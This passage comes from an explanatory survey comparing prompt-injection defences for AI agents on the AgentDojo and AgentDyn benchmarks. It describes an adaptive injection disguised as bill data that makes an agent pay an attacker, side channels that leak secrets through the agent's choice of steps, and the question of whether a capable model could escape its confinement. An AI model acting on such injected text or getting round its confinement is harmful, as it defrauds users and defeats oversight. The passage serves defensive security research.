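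These are some of the results for an agent using GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard detects and removes suspicious sentences. DRIFT plans the steps in advance and has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE, which several of the same researchers built, blocks a call if a sensitive input, such as a payee, came from untrusted content rather than the user.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
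|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard failed to stop an injection disguised as ordinary data, which the standard attack had not tested. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the standard injection was a message to the "AI assistant", and PIGuard deleted most of it. The adaptive version looked like part of the bill, with a verification fee of 0.01 and a notice that the payee's account had changed. It contained no recognisable command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

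CaMeL held up best against the adaptive attack, which succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases with any of the five models, and only in the travel environment. But CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the seven points reported with o3. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The evidence so far is mixed. The drop was smallest with GPT-5.4-mini, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash went from completing 89.5% of tasks without a defence to 38.6% with CaMeL.

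Ma and colleagues also found that attacks generally succeed more often when the user lets the text determine what the system does, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent usually did not show this pattern, although with DeepSeek-v4-Flash it let through 5 of the 24 attacks on these open-ended requests.

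The adaptive rates for Progent and DRIFT are lower bounds. To save money, the team tuned the attacks against versions of these defences that used a cheaper model, then measured them against versions using GPT-4o. The team mostly searched for better wording, but an attacker who knew the exact rules of CaMeL or ROPE might also look for a permitted action that does harm.

### Tasks that change along the way

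AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead, because nearly all of its tasks allow it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark in which none do. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. With GPT-4o and the standard attack, the results were:

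| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models, so its perfect security score has no practical value here. It writes its program before reading the login page, and the program has no step for logging in. Progent can update its rules, but with more than 30 tools to choose from, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

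Every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, which makes it as extreme as AgentDojo in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. In a real product, a person could approve some of the steps that these systems refuse.

A redesigned system can resist attacks without losing much usefulness. ROPE restricts where sensitive values may come from but leaves the agent free to change its plan. When Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 59.1% to 2.9%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 46.7% for the undefended agent to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

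### When the check works and data still leaks

As with the clinic booking that hints at an illness, an agent's choice of actions can reveal a secret even when the policy check works perfectly. Security engineers call such a route a side channel. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two versions of a user's data that differ only in their secrets, and g is the effect of one particular sequence of steps. FIDES guarantees that

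$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that an outsider sees no difference. The same steps therefore look the same whatever the secrets are. But the agent may choose different steps for $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the guarantee does not cover that choice.

For example, a program might read a private digit and fetch an attacker's web page that many times. No request contains the digit, but the attacker can count the requests. Six rounds would reveal a six-digit login code. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system. One used indirect dependencies of this general kind, and the other used an error that an attacker could trigger. If the error stops the program only when a secret has a certain value, the attacker can learn something about the secret from whether the next request arrives.

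Labels can also be wrong from the start, and the published tests would seldom reveal this. For their AgentDojo runs, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. This gives a clear test of the policy, but a real developer has no list of the fields attackers will target. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

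A single label may also cover text by several authors. AgentDojo puts some injections in the main text of a harmless person's website, whereas AgentDyn puts them in an advertising banner, where a stranger could buy space. Code that labels the whole page by its web address would give the advertiser's text the same trust as the site owner's.

Finally, some actions never reach the check. An agent may be able to delete a file through a file tool, a shell command or a button on the screen, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a rule must cover every route to be useful. Most of the tested systems check tool calls but not the wording of answers. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text, so a poisoned document could still give a user a false summary.

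### Could a capable model break out?

In all of these tests, the attacker is someone who writes text. But a more capable model might itself find a flaw in the code that confines it, either because an attacker manipulated it or while pursuing its task. On this view, controls outside the model will fail when people need them most, and the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face seems to support this.

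*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the boundary was incomplete, so the incident does not show that confinement is bound to fail. The paper adds that engineers can tighten explicit rules without losing earlier protection. If P is the set of permitted actions and P′ is a smaller set within it, then

$$P' \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every action that } P \text{ forbids, } P' \text{ also forbids}$$

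provided that the code enforcing the rules still works. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since it may fix one weakness and open another.

The reply is right about this incident, but it does not fully answer the objection. After any escape, somebody can say that the boundary was incomplete, and a capable model may be better than its designers at finding the gap. The paper acknowledges that complete boundaries are hard to build and test. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that can run arbitrary programs on shared computers. A shopping assistant that can only fetch reviews and request a purchase gives even a very capable model far fewer ways around the boundary.

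AgentDojo's usual attacks cannot settle the question because they must first get the model to misbehave. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* describes a more direct test. The agent runs in a compartment isolated by seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and can access only the functions its task needs. In one version, a script replaces the model and acts as an attacker with full control of the agent, so the result no longer depends on whether the model would resist. This puts Brauchler's design exercise into practice. However, the script can try only the attacks its author thought of, so testing the objection itself would require a strong model that is actively looking for a way out.
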